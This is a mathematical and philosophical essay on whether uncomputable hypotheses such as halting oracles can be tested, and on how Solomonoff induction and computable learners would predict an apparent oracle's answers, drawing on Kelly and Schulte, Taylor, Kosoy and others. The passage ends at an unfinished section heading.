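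Weaker standards allow a method to change its verdict. A method decides a hypothesis in the limit if its outputs eventually settle on the right verdict, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. It verifies a hypothesis in the limit if its outputs settle on 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true. It refutes a hypothesis in the limit if its outputs settle on 0 exactly when the hypothesis is false.

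Some hypotheses about a stream of 0s and 1s show the differences:

- "No 1 ever appears." A program can refute this with certainty by waiting for a 1.
- "Exactly one 1 appears." A program can decide this in the limit by outputting 0 until it sees a 1, then outputting 1, and going back to 0 for good if it sees another.
- "Only finitely many 1s appear." A program can verify this in the limit by outputting 0 whenever it reads a 1 and 1 whenever it reads a 0.
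- "Infinitely many 1s appear." A program can refute this in the limit by outputting each symbol as it reads it.

If more than one observation is possible at each stage, no method can verify a complete hypothesis with certainty, because the observation after the verdict might not match the prediction. Kelly and Schulte credit this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

For the other kinds of test, Kelly and Schulte ask how hard the predictions can be to compute. They measure this by the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. "Does this program halt?" is on the first level, because it asks whether there is a step at which the program stops. "Does this program halt on every input?" is on the second level, because it asks whether for every input there is such a step. Their Theorem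 5.1 gives these results for complete hypotheses:

| What a program can do with the hypothesis | Finitely many possible observations | Infinitely many possible observations |
|---|---|---|
| Refute it with certainty | Predictions are computable | No limit |
| Decide it in the limit | Predictions are computable | No limit |
| Verify it in the limit | Predictions are computable | No limit |
| Refute it in the limit | No limit | No limit |

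"No limit" means that some hypotheses of this kind have predictions beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

### Finitely many possible observations

Suppose that every observation is 0 or 1, and that a program R refutes some complete hypothesis with certainty. Let s be the one stream on which the hypothesis is true. We can compute the nth symbol of s using only R:

1. List all strings of n symbols.
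2. Run R on each string, one symbol at a time, and cross out the string if R outputs 0 at any point.
3. If all the remaining strings have the same nth symbol, output that symbol and stop. Otherwise, repeat the procedure with strings that are one symbol longer.

The answer is correct because R never rejects s, so the string that s begins with always remains on the list. If all the remaining strings have the same nth symbol, that symbol is also the nth symbol of s.

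We also need to show that the procedure stops. Suppose it doesn't. Then at every length, at least one string with the wrong nth symbol remains. There are only two possible first symbols, so infinitely many of these strings must begin with the same one. Among those, infinitely many must have the same second symbol, and so on. Continuing this way forever gives an infinite stream that has the wrong nth symbol and that R never rejects. But the hypothesis is false on this stream, so R must eventually reject it, which is a contradiction. The step from infinitely many strings to an infinite stream is called König's lemma, and it requires that only finitely many symbols can come next.

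For example, a slow refuter for the hypothesis "every symbol is 0" might check the first symbol after reading two, the second after reading four, and the third after reading six. We can find the third prediction by running this refuter on all strings of increasing length. At length five, it has not rejected 00100, so the third symbol is not yet settled. At length six, 8 of the 64 strings remain, and all of them have 0 as their third symbol, so we can conclude that the hypothesis predicts 0 there, even though the refuter only rejects strings.

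No program can refute with certainty the hypothesis that a stream of 0s and 1s is the halting sequence, because such a program would give us a way to compute the halting sequence.

A similar proof covers verification in the limit. Suppose a program V verifies a complete hypothesis in the limit. Then, for some number N, V outputs only 1s from the Nth symbol of s onwards, while on any other stream it outputs something else infinitely often. We can therefore cross out a string whenever V outputs anything but 1 at or after the Nth symbol, and the rest of the proof is as before. The resulting program contains N, and there may be no way to find N. So a program for the predictions must exist, but someone who has V may be unable to write it.

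Assigning probabilities doesn't avoid the result. Suppose a program outputs a degree of belief that approaches 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Kelly and Schulte point out that if we replace every value above one half with 1 and every other value with 0, the program decides the hypothesis in the limit. So the hypothesis's predictions are computable in this case too.

Refutation in the limit is the exception, as the halting sequence shows. After reading n answers, a program can run each of the first n programs for n steps and count how many answers agree with the results before the first mismatch. It outputs 1 if this count is a new high and 0 otherwise. If every answer is right, the count keeps reaching new highs, because every program that halts is eventually seen to halt. If some answer is wrong, the count eventually stays below that answer's position, and the outputs settle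 on 0. The test is weak because, even when every answer is right, there may be very long runs of 0s between the 1s, and nobody could tell during such a run whether the outputs had settled on 0.

### Observations that include their own evidence

If infinitely many observations are possible, the proof fails because we can't list all strings of a given length. The result is also false in this case. Consider the stream whose nth observation is the exact number of steps after which the nth program halts, or "never halts" if it doesn't. A tester can check a reported number of steps by running the program for that long, and can expose a false "never halts" by running the program until it halts. A program can therefore find any mistake in finite time, so if the hypothesis that every observation is correct is false, the program will refute it with certainty. But no program can compute the correct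 stream, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

Kelly and Schulte prove that the predictions of a refutable hypothesis can be far harder to compute than this. They start from a result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays about truth in arithmetic and use a long series of questions about Turing machines. The same method is easier to follow with statements about whole numbers.

Some statements, such as "7 + 5 = 12", can be checked by calculation. Longer statements can be built from these using "not", "and" and "there is a number x such that". ("Every number is A" becomes "there is no number that is not A".) All the statements are numbered, and the nth observation in the stream labels the nth statement "true" or "false". If the statement begins with "there is a number x" and its label is "true", the observation also includes the smallest number that makes it true. For example, the observation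 for "there is a number x such that x × x = 49" is "true, 7".

The hypothesis is that every observation in the stream is correct. To test it, a program looks for any of these faults:

- The label of a statement that it can check by calculation is wrong.
- A statement and its negation have the same label.
- The label of "A and B" does not fit the labels of A and B.
- The label of "there is a number x such that A(x)" is "true, 7", but the label of A(7) is "false" or the label of A(k) is "true" for some k below 7. (The same applies to any other number in place of 7.)
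- The label of "there is a number x such that A(x)" is "false", but the label of A(k) is "true" for some k.

A correct stream has none of these faults, but we must still show that every incorrect stream has at least one. Among the statements with incorrect observations, choose one with the fewest logical words ("not", "and" and "there is"). The observations for all the simpler statements inside it are then correct. If the chosen statement can be checked by calculation alone, the program finds the mistake that way. If it is "not B", the label of B is correct, so "not B" and B have the same label. The case of "A and B" is similar.

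If the chosen statement is "there is a number x such that A(x)" and it is incorrectly labelled "false", then some A(k) is true. A(k) is simpler, so its label is "true", which conflicts with the label "false" and is therefore a fault. If the label is "true, 7" and this is incorrect, then either A(7) is false or A is true of a smaller number. In both cases the label conflicts with the labels of simpler statements. Every fault involves only a few observations, so the program finds it in finite time.

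The program has therefore refuted a complete hypothesis with certainty, although the hypothesis's predictions include the answers to the halting problem and to the questions on every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and no single level contains them all. Logicians express this by distinguishing implicit from explicit definitions. Simpson (2013), in *Harrington's results on arithmetical singletons*, notes that arithmetical truth is implicitly definable, because the set of true statements is the only set that satisfies a certain condition stated in arithmetic. But truth is not explicitly definable, because no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements.

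Refutation depends on the numbers in the observations. If we kept only the labels, a stream could label "there is a number x such that A(x)" as "true" and label A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on all as "false". At least one of these labels must be wrong, but at any given time the tester has seen only finitely many of the A(k), and the next one might be labelled "true". A program can therefore refute the labels-only hypothesis only in the limit, which is the bottom row of the table.

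There must also be no computable limit on how large the numbers are. Gerdes (2023) proves in *A Π⁰₂ Singleton of Minimal Arithmetic Degree* that anyone who has an upper limit for each number in such a stream can compute the whole stream, because only finitely many observations are then possible at each position and the proof for 0s and 1s applies. In the example of the halting programs, the running times therefore grow faster than any computable function, as the busy beaver numbers do.

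Kelly and Schulte designed their hypothesis for the proof and left open whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest has the same properties. Their result disproves the general claim that testing a theory requires computing its predictions, but it doesn't establish that scientists have ever tested a theory this way.

### Why the verdict comes late

A program that refutes an uncomputable complete hypothesis can't always reject it as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program rejected every string of observations that contradicts the hypothesis, and never permanently rejected the hypothesis when it was true. To find the nth prediction, we could search through all strings of at least n observations until we found one that the program didn't reject. That string would agree with the hypothesis, so its nth observation would be the prediction.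 The predictions would then be computable, which contradicts the assumption that the hypothesis is uncomputable.

In the stream of running times, the delay comes from running the programs. If the stream gives "never halts" for a program that stops after a trillion steps, the data already contradict the hypothesis, but the tester needs a trillion steps to discover it. In the stream of arithmetical statements, more computing time may not be enough, because the tester may have to wait for more data. The label of a statement A(7) may appear much later in the stream than the statement that depends on it. Kelly and Schulte suggest that this blurs the usual boundary between logic and observation, because the tester needs future data to find out whether the past data were consistent with the theory.

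This is a problem for Bayesian learners. Because they update by discarding every possibility that the data rule out, they must give a hypothesis probability zero as soon as the data contradict it, even if the contradiction is hard to find. Kelly and Schulte conclude that no Bayesian learner whose method is definable in arithmetic, and so no computable one, can approach the right verdict about their hypothesis on every stream, although an ordinary program that waits can.

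A note in the paper adds that every Bayesian learner approaches the right verdict on a set of streams to which it gives probability 1. This guarantee means little here, because a computable Bayesian learner must give the hypothesis probability zero from the start. If it gave the hypothesis any positive probability, that probability would never fall to zero while the data agreed with the hypothesis, and the search described above would then compute the predictions, which is impossible. The learner is right "with probability 1" only because it has already ruled out the one stream on which it would be wrong. Yudkowsky's 2012 warning about worlds that a learner can never come to believe in applies to this case.

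### A halting oracle that reports running times

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor used a similar idea to argue that hypercomputation is a meaningful hypothesis. Taylor started from the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific hypothesis must be refutable, and asked whether "this box is a halting oracle" meets it. The hypothesis doesn't meet the criterion if the box answers only "halts" or "never halts", because a tester has no general way to expose a false "halts".

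Taylor then considered a box that must give more information, which she called a constructive halting oracle. If a program never halts, the box returns a special symbol for "never". If the program does halt, the box returns a number of steps within which the program must stop. Suppose the box returns 5,000. The tester runs the program for 5,000 steps, and if it is still running, the box is not a constructive halting oracle. A false "never" is exposed when the program stops, so a program can refute the hypothesis with certainty. The hypothesis is incomplete because it allows any sufficiently large number. Requiring the exact number of steps would make it complete, and the same as the hypothesis about running times described above.

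Taylor extended the argument to stronger oracles by treating each question as a game. For example, nobody has proved or disproved that for every number n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. The box first chooses "true" or "false". If it chooses "true", the tester names a number n and the box must produce such a pair above n. If it chooses "false", the box must name an n above which there are no such pairs, and the tester looks for one. If the box chose wrongly, some sequence of moves by the tester defeats it, and the tester can find that sequence by trying them all. Statements with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" need more moves, but the same reasoning applies to every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

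Taylor concluded that anyone who accepts refutable statements as meaningful must also accept that calling a box a hypercomputer is meaningful. Taylor allowed that physics or other evidence might still make such a box very unlikely.

### Numbers that never end

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI, objected that a real learner can take in only finitely many bits at a time. Because the number could be arbitrarily large, the box would have to print it digit by digit, and the learner wouldn't know in advance how many digits to expect. A false oracle could answer "halts" and then print digits forever.

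Such a box need not contradict itself. Let C be a program that searches a set of axioms for a contradiction and halts if it finds one, like the 748-state machine in the previous section. The axioms C searches are those of Peano arithmetic, a standard system for the whole numbers. If they are consistent, C never halts, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. We can therefore add "C halts" to the axioms without creating a contradiction, and some mathematical structure satisfies all of them together. This structure, called a non-standard model of arithmetic, contains 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers, plus additional elements that are larger than every ordinary number. In this model, C halts after a number of steps that is one of those additional elements.

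A box that followed the non-standard model would answer "halts" for C. If the tester asked whether the number of steps was above a million, or above 10^100, the box would answer yes each time. If the tester asked for the number's digits, the list would never end. No calculation and no proof from the axioms would contradict the box. Stronger axioms might let the tester prove that C never halts, but the box's makers could then use a non-standard model of the stronger axioms.

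The tester could also set a deadline and reject any number not fully printed by then. But a true oracle would fail this test too. Running times grow faster than any computable function, so whatever program calculates the deadlines, some halting programs will have running times with too many digits to print in time.

Taylor accepted the objection, called it important, and added a note that the argument assumes the oracle returns a standard natural number.

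Kosoy's objection is consistent with Kelly and Schulte's table. Gerdes translates a stream of numbers into bits by writing the number i as i ones followed by a zero, so that 3, 0, 2 becomes 11100110. Some streams of bits, such as a stream of all ones, don't represent any sequence of numbers, because one of the numbers never ends. A hypothesis about the bits must therefore include the claim that every number ends, and a program can refute this claim only in the limit. The translation moves Taylor's hypothesis (in its complete form) from the top right of the table (certain refutation, infinitely many possible observations) to the bottom left (refutation in the limit, two possible observations). The predictions can be uncomputable in both cells, but after the move the learner is no longer guaranteed a final verdict.

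Much therefore depends on whether a learner may assume that every reading of its instruments will end. Someone who understood how the box worked might have good reason to assume this. A learner that sees only the bits can't conclusively test either this assumption or the claim that the box is a halting oracle.

### Kosoy's theorem

Kosoy presented the objection as a special case of a general theorem that a computable procedure can asymptotically test a complete hypothesis about the environment only if the hypothesis describes a computable environment. In another discussion, Kosoy stated the result for a box supposed to compute a function h. If h is uncomputable, no sequence of computable tests produces a degree of belief that approaches 1 when the box computes h and 0 when it doesn't.

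This agrees with Kelly and Schulte's theorem for finitely many observations. Suppose the box answers each question with a bit, and its answers don't depend on the order of the questions. If we ask all possible questions in a fixed order, the answers form a stream of 0s and 1s, and "the box computes h" is a complete hypothesis about that stream. As we saw above, we can turn a tester whose degree of belief approaches the right value into one that decides the hypothesis in the limit, so h must be computable. Letting the tester choose the questions makes no difference, because a program that reads the whole stream can wait for the answer to the chosen question.

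The other participant in that discussion objected that nobody can fully test an ordinary computer either. Kosoy replied that the two cases differ in principle. If h is computable, the tester can calculate each answer and compare it with the box's. The tester can then raise their degree of belief towards 1 as long as the answers match, and drop it to 0 at the first mismatch. They may never be certain, but their degree of belief approaches the right value in every case. If h is uncomputable, no computable method approaches the right value in every case, however long the tester continues.

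I find Kosoy's reply convincing about what is possible with unlimited time. It is less relevant to a tester who has only a century, because the previous section's finite boxes could pass every test in that time whether or not h was computable.

### What a program can refute without a complete hypothesis

The theorem holds only for complete hypotheses. When only finitely many observations are possible and a program can refute an incomplete hypothesis with certainty, Kelly and Schulte prove the weaker result that a program can list all of the hypothesis's predictions. It uses the same procedure as before. If the hypothesis predicts the nth symbol, the procedure eventually crosses out all the strings with a different nth symbol and stops. If the hypothesis makes no prediction about the nth symbol, the procedure runs for ever, and there is no general way to tell which will happen.

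After Kosoy's objection, Taylor described a hypothesis of this kind, about a box that is asked about programs that output 0 or 1 if they halt. If a program halts, the box must give its output, and if it never halts, the box may answer either 0 or 1. Taylor called the box an arbitration oracle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described the same task under the name "consistent guessing problem".

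A program can refute the claim that a box is an arbitration oracle, because the box can only be wrong about programs that halt, and the tester can run those programs to check. But no program can be an arbitration oracle, for much the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. If one could, a second program could use it to predict its own output and then output the opposite. A learner that reads one bit at a time can therefore refute the hypothesis, even though no computable box satisfies it.

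Taylor also argued that nothing stronger than an arbitration oracle is refutable in this setting. With such an oracle, one can label the statements of arithmetic true or false, one at a time. For each statement, one writes a program that searches for a proof or a disproof from the axioms of Peano arithmetic and the labels already chosen. The program outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a disproof, and the oracle's answer becomes the statement's label. If the axioms are consistent, the labels never contradict them or one another. A box could use these labels to imitate a halting oracle, or any stronger oracle that arithmetic can define, and no proof from the axioms would show that it was an imitation. The imitation would sometimes be wrong, because "C halts" could receive the label "true".

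Kosoy's example is the hypothesis that a box answers halting questions correctly according to some model of Peano arithmetic. A true halting oracle satisfies this hypothesis, and so does the box that claims C halts, but no computable box does. A learner could therefore become increasingly confident that the box was a hypercomputer without ever learning which one. Kosoy expected this confidence to grow extremely slowly, because fairly simple rival explanations would remain plausible for an uncomputably long time.

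How a learner should make predictions from such a hypothesis is a separate problem, but storing and testing it requires only a finite program. Kosoy therefore regards the hypothesis as computable in a sense, although every box that satisfies it is uncomputable. So a hypothesis about an uncomputable world can meet the programmer's requirement that an AI's hypotheses be computable, provided it leaves some observations unspecified.

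## What does a learner with only computable hypotheses predict when it meets a halting oracle?

In Dai's story, aliens offer to sell people boxes that they say are halting oracles, and an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud must approve the sale. The free sample has passed every test, but the AI forbids the sale. It uses Solomonoff's prior, in which every hypothesis is a program, so it says that halting oracles have zero probability and that the sample answered every question correctly by chance. Dai concluded that Solomonoff's theory doesn't fully capture what people mean by induction, because people would accept an uncomputable phenomenon if they saw enough evidence for it.

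The AI is right that its prior gives no weight to a true halting oracle, but the learner need not attribute the box's record to luck. A learner that uses Solomonoff induction would come to predict the answers very well.

### Why a true oracle gets no weight

Suppose the scientists ask about programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the box is a true oracle, its answers form the halting sequence. No program outputs this sequence, but that alone doesn't show that the learner gives it probability zero. Infinitely many programs contribute to M, the Solomonoff probability, and their contributions might add up to a positive probability.

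The probability that M gives to the first n correct answers can only fall as n grows, and it approaches zero. Suppose instead that it settled at 3%. After enough answers, the probability of the record so far would be below 4%. From then on, at most one continuation of any given length could have a probability above 2%, since two would add up to more than 4%. The correct continuation would be that one, because its probability would be at least 3%. A program can approximate M from below, so it could wait until some continuation rose above 2% and then print it. That program would print the halting sequence, which no program can do. The argument works for any positive number in place of 3%.

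The learner therefore gives probability zero to the box always being right, and no finite record of its answers can change this. Dai added that a prior based on a more powerful kind of computer would have the same problem with even more powerful computers.

A learner can give an infinite record probability zero and still become very confident about the next observation. For example, a simpler learner might watch a coin of unknown bias, starting with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under this prior, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, the probability of n heads in a row is 1/(n + 1). This falls to zero as n grows, so the learner gives probability zero to the coin landing heads forever. Yet after a million heads, it gives the next head a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002. Its total log loss by then is about 20 bits, compared with a million bits for a learner that always assumes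 the coin is fair.

### How a count replaces a million answers

Solomonoff induction does about as well on the halting oracle, because the answers have a much shorter description than they seem to. If five of eight programs halt, after 3, 4, 7, 10 and 200 steps, someone who knows only that five halt can work out all eight answers by running the programs side by side until five have stopped. That happens at step 200, and the other three will never stop.

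The count has to be right. With a count of 4, the procedure would stop at step 10 and wrongly label the 200-step program "never halts", while a count of 6 would make it run forever.

If k of the first N programs halt, N and k determine all N answers. Let N be 2^20, or 1,048,576, which is about 120 years of questions at one an hour. At least one of these programs never halts, so k is less than 2^20 and fits in 20 bits. The exponent 20 takes about nine more bits in a code that marks its own end. All N answers can therefore be described in about 30 bits, plus a constant c, the same for every N, for the instructions that run the programs and count the ones that halt.

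A program of that length contributes at least 2^(−30−c) to M, so the learner's total log loss on the million answers is at most about 30 + c bits. The learner makes a mistake when it gives the right answer a probability of one half or less. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the loss, so the learner makes at most about 30 + c mistakes. If the instructions took 1,000 bits, it would make at most 1,030 mistakes in over a million questions, or about one in a thousand. The hypothesis of pure chance loses one bit on every question, for a total of 1,048,576 bits.

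According to Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, the probabilities that the learner gave to the wrong answers add up to at most the length of the description in bits times the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), plus a constant. For a description of 1,030 bits, that limit is about 714, plus the constant.

Longer records need only slightly longer descriptions. Each doubling of N adds one digit to k, and the exponent grows much more slowly than that. For 2^40 questions, about a trillion, the description takes about 51 + c bits, so going from a million questions to a trillion raises the limit on mistakes by about 22.

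Jānis Barzdiņš proved the underlying result in *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong…* (1968). It concerns recursively enumerable sets, which are sets whose members a program can list. The set of programs that halt is one example. As quoted in *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008), Barzdiņš's lemma states that for every such set there is a constant c such that the first n yes-or-no answers about membership can be described in at most log₂ n + c bits to someone who already knows n. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) adds that for some of these sets the description can never be shorter than log₂ n bits.

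A description of the first n answers that must also specify n can be twice as long. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* gives 2 log n + c as the general upper limit on its length and shows that some sets need descriptions nearly that long. A learner that predicts one answer at a time avoids most of the extra length, because M includes programs that print more answers than the learner has seen. For example, after 700,000 questions, the program that prints the answers to 2^20 questions still contributes its full weight to M.

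The AI in Dai's story went from "no true oracle" to "pure chance" without considering size-bounded oracles. Each program in the derivation describes one, and Moshe Looks guessed that the box was one too. When the record passes one size limit, the learner's weight moves to programs with a higher limit. The AI could therefore have announced that the box was almost certainly not a true oracle and that its next answer would almost certainly be right. The AI would have to wait for the kth program to stop before making this prediction, which can take longer than any computable bound, but running time doesn't matter in Solomonoff's theory.

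### The same information in a few digits

Suppose the aliens sell a device that prints the binary digits of Chaitin's omega instead of answering halting questions. Omega is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program, where each program must mark its own end. A program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so omega is the sum of 2^(−l) over all the programs that halt.

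The first n binary digits of omega are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose the first three digits are 101, so omega is at least 0.625 and less than 0.75. We run all programs side by side and add 2^(−l) to a total whenever a program of l bits halts. Once the total reaches 0.625, no other program of three bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 0.125 and take the total to 0.75 or more. With 20 digits, the same procedure covers all programs of up to 20 bits, and there are about two million strings of that length or less.

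No program much shorter than n bits can print the first n digits of omega. Suppose a program of n − 100 bits did. A slightly longer program could use the digits to find every halting program of up to n bits, run them all, and print a string that none of them prints. That string would have no program of n bits or fewer, which contradicts the existence of the longer program unless its extra instructions take more than 100 bits. The length of those instructions doesn't depend on n, so any saving is limited to a constant. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a lower limit of n − log n − 2 log log n bits, less a constant, for a description that may take n as given. For 1,000 digits this is about 983 bits, less the constant.

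Because of this, the learner can't do much better than chance at predicting the digits of omega. By a theorem of Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr, its total log loss on the first n digits stays within a constant of n bits, the loss from giving each digit even odds. It loses about 20 bits on twenty digits, but only about 30 + c bits on a million halting answers. According to the lecture notes, the difference is one of density, since the first n halting answers contain at most about log n bits of information, while omega stores the same information as densely as possible.

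So "pure chance" fairly describes the learner's predictions about the omega device, but not its predictions about the halting box. A person who knows the definition of omega has the same difficulty, because nobody can use that definition to work out more than a few digits.

In a LessWrong discussion of Dai's story, one participant replaced the box with a sheet of paper showing a thousand digits of omega. People confirm the first few digits quickly and then a few more in each generation. The participant argued that people would grow more confident in the sheet, but Solomonoff induction would still give the next digit a 50% chance of being correct, however many had been confirmed. But reading a digit and checking it are separate observations. A probability of 50% is right for digit 500 before the learner has read it. Once the learner has read the whole sheet, each check repeats a digit it has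 already seen, and "the checks agree with the sheet" is a very short rule. The dispute over Christopher King's defence of Solomonoff induction was also mainly about whether the learner can pick up such a rule when the digits themselves look random.

### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

King, whose argument about uncomputable universes appears in the first section, once thought Solomonoff induction arbitrary because it assigns probability 1 to the universe being computable, even though someone might find a halting oracle floating in space. King dropped this objection after deciding that the programs in the mixture represent methods of reasoning, not possible worlds. If the Church–Turing thesis is right about systematic procedures, the mixture includes every systematic prediction method a human could use. By dominance, Solomonoff induction then loses at most a constant number of bits more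 than the human does, whatever produces the data.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical assessment of the theory, draws the same distinction. One reason to value a predictor is that it is reliable whenever a computable process generates the data, but calling it universal for that reason assumes that nature is computable, which is hard to evaluate. Another reason is that it does nearly as well as every computable predictor on every finite sequence. Sterkenburg compares this second reason to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but it may be possible to prove that it succeeds if any method does. Sterkenburg doesn't accept that Solomonoff induction is a universal method, because the mixture is not itself a computable predictor.

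King illustrated the argument with a dialogue between Bob, a human, and Alice, who uses Solomonoff induction. Bob finds an orb that emits the digits of omega, and the first two decimal digits match those he has calculated himself. Alice is surprised by about six and a half bits, the information in two decimal digits. Bob says he can now predict the orb, then remembers that he can't compute its digits. He then uses the digits already emitted to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove. Alice has noticed the same connection, because some of her programs read the orb's output and use it to predict other things.

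A commenter objected that Alice could not learn this connection, because Solomonoff induction would treat the digits' "spookily predictive" record as a coincidence and would not predict that it would continue. King replied that it is easy to write a program that treats the orb's digits as random but uses them as a halting oracle when predicting anything else. If such a program makes better predictions, it gains weight, and finite evidence is enough for it to overtake the programs that assume a coincidence.

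The two agreed on a simpler example, in which two orbs take turns emitting binary digits and the second always emits the same digit as the first. A program that treats all the digits as coin tosses, and the match as a coincidence, loses two bits on each pair. A program that treats only the first orb's digits as coin tosses and copies them for the second loses one bit. If the copying program is 100 bits longer, it starts with 2^(−100) times the weight of the other, catches up after 100 pairs, and has about a million times the weight after 120.

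### Learning a pattern among unpredictable data

Dominance limits the learner's total loss but not its loss on the second orb alone, so comparing two programs doesn't settle how the whole mixture behaves. In principle, the learner could predict the first orb's digits unusually well and the copies badly. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied this problem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), using a sequence in which the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. They remark that any child would soon see the pattern, and a truly intelligent predictor should too.

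Whether M learns to predict the repeated bits can depend on whether it is normalized. M is only a semimeasure, so it can reserve some probability for the sequence ending. Solomonoff preferred a normalized version, which divides the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum. Lattimore and colleagues show that the probability this version gives the repeated bits approaches 1, whatever the other bits are. The same holds for any bits that a computable rule predicts correctly, even if the rule makes no prediction for the rest. Without normalization, the probability can fail to approach 1 even for repeated bits, because M keeps reserving some probability for the sequence ending rather than giving it to the wrong bit.

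An extension of the theorem applies to King's orb. Suppose the orb emits one digit of omega at a time, and after the nth digit a halting box answers questions about all n-bit programs. The rule for predicting the box is to run all programs until the total described above reaches the value of the digits seen so far. If the digits are false, this might never finish, so the rule doesn't give a result for every possible record. Lattimore and colleagues require only that it give a result on the record that actually occurs, and it always does when the digits of omega are true. The learner's predictions of the box's answers therefore approach certainty, although it still treats each new digit from the orb as a coin toss.

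The 2011 proof relies on a result that other mathematicians had communicated privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of it. They give their own proof for rules that a program can check on every record, which covers the two orbs but not the rule for omega. They also show how fast the learning is. The squares of the probabilities that the learner gives to the wrong symbol, added up over all the bits the rule predicts, have a finite sum. Each mistake adds at least one quarter to this sum, so the learner makes only finitely many. Without the squaring, the sum can grow without limit, though very slowly.

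These results also matter for the original halting box, because real scientists would not ask about programs in numerical order. If they chose the questions by tossing coins, the learner's expected log loss on the answers would have about the same limit as before, because no predictor could offset bad predictions of the answers by predicting the coin tosses better than chance on average. If they chose the questions another way, the sequence of questions might be very hard to describe even though the rule for answering them was simple. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a learner that sorts film files into colour and black-and-white. The sorting rule is fairly easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex.

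For questions about the first 2^20 programs, "wait until k have stopped" is a computable rule, so the learner makes finitely many mistakes whatever order the questions come in. The proven bound on those mistakes grows exponentially with the length of the rule, so it is much weaker than 30 + c. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have a far better bound for sorting rules that run within a fixed computable time, but the halting rule exceeds every such time limit as the number of programs grows. They do not know whether the exponential bound can be improved in general.

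### Does the learner have any use for the oracle?

The commenter who raised the coincidence objection granted that King might be right but had trouble seeing how it would work in practice. Nobody runs a program forever in the physical world, so a halting oracle's answers rarely imply a definite physical prediction. Solomonoff induction also assumes unlimited computing power, so it has little need for an oracle. The only clear examples the commenter could think of were cases where one uncomputable thing helped to predict another, as with the two orbs.

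This is a fair criticism of King's example about theorems. Whether mathematicians will publish a proof by a given date depends on a finite search, which a program in Alice's mixture could do without the orb. Bob needs the orb because he can't search fast enough. The orb helps Alice only if something else in the world, such as a second oracle, depends on the halting problem as a whole.

Someone asked Kosoy whether, in a world where shops on every corner sold apparently infallible halting boxes, it would be better to build an AI with a prior over hypercomputable worlds or one that used Solomonoff induction. Kosoy's position was much like King's. Kosoy wanted the AI to use the boxes, and accepted that this could be described as having a prior over hypercomputable worlds. But Kosoy preferred to say that the AI had computable hypotheses about how the boxes' output corresponded to its sensor readings,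 because nobody can ever know that the hardware is really a hypercomputer. The questioner asked whether this reasoning would also rule out ordinary computers too powerful for a human mind to check. Kosoy agreed that in some sense it would, although people could still check an ordinary computer very slowly.

On either account, the AI can use a box without having a hypothesis that the box is a true oracle. This weakens Dai's example, since the AI in the story had no reason to expect the box to fail. The AI and the human buyers may still believe different things, though.

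### What a matching prediction leaves out

A person who trusts the box can be 99% sure that its next answer will be right while having no idea what the answer will be. Solomonoff induction gives probabilities to observations, such as the box printing "halts". Whether the answer is right also depends on a mathematical fact, and the learner has no separate probabilities for mathematical facts. It can express confidence in the box only through predictions about other observations, such as that nobody will ever see a program stop after the box has answered "never halts".

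Some participants in the forum discussions hoped to get around this by treating a human as one of the programs. If a human brain is computable and can become convinced that a box is a halting oracle, some program in the mixture reasons as that human does. If the human's predictions succeed, the program gains weight, so perhaps the learner becomes convinced too. Others answered that computing the output of someone's reasoning is not the same as believing it. The learner does adopt the human's predictions, because its own are a weighted average of its programs' predictions. But that average includes only predictions about observations, not the program's reasons for them, including any belief in oracles.

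Suppose the box has answered the first million questions correctly, and a ticket pays one dollar if it is right about every question up to the trillionth. The organizers settle the bet with a second alien box, which has always agreed with the first. A learner that has picked up the copying rule expects the boxes to keep agreeing, so it may be willing to pay nearly a dollar for the ticket. But the shortest description of the correct answers grows by about one bit each time the record doubles, or 20 bits between a million questions and a trillion. If the constants roughly cancel, the learner gives the correct answers a probability of only about one in a million. It therefore considers it very likely that both boxes will depart from the true halting sequence somewhere along the way. A person who believed that both boxes were oracles would expect them to match the true sequence whenever they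 agreed.

There is a similar gap for questions that nobody asks. The learner has a probability for each answer the box might give to a question that could still be asked, but it has no observation to predict if the question is too long for anyone ever to write down. The participant who imagined the sheet of paper considered this a real loss. Each unchecked digit on the sheet is either right or wrong, and if they are all right, people who trust the sheet have a more accurate belief than the learner, even if they can never win money with it. Another participant preferred to say that Solomonoff induction has beliefs only about future observations, not about the external world. King's defence fits this second view, but it doesn't satisfy someone who wants a theory of induction to cover beliefs about the world as well.

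How much the box is worth depends on the buyer. An exact Solomonoff learner would gain little from it, because after a finite number of mistakes it could predict nearly all of the next million answers without asking. A trillion answers contain at most about 51 + c bits that it could not have predicted, while the sheet with a thousand digits of omega contains about a thousand, so a learner paying by the bit might well prefer the sheet. Human buyers would prefer the box because it gives an answer every hour, and nobody could wait long enough to extract more than a few halting answers from the sheet. The box would be just as useful to them if it were only a size-bounded oracle whose limit lay above any question they will ask. An AI advising them could therefore approve a price based on the answers they expect to use, while still giving zero probability to the aliens' claim.

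## Can a computable learner cover all computable hypotheses?

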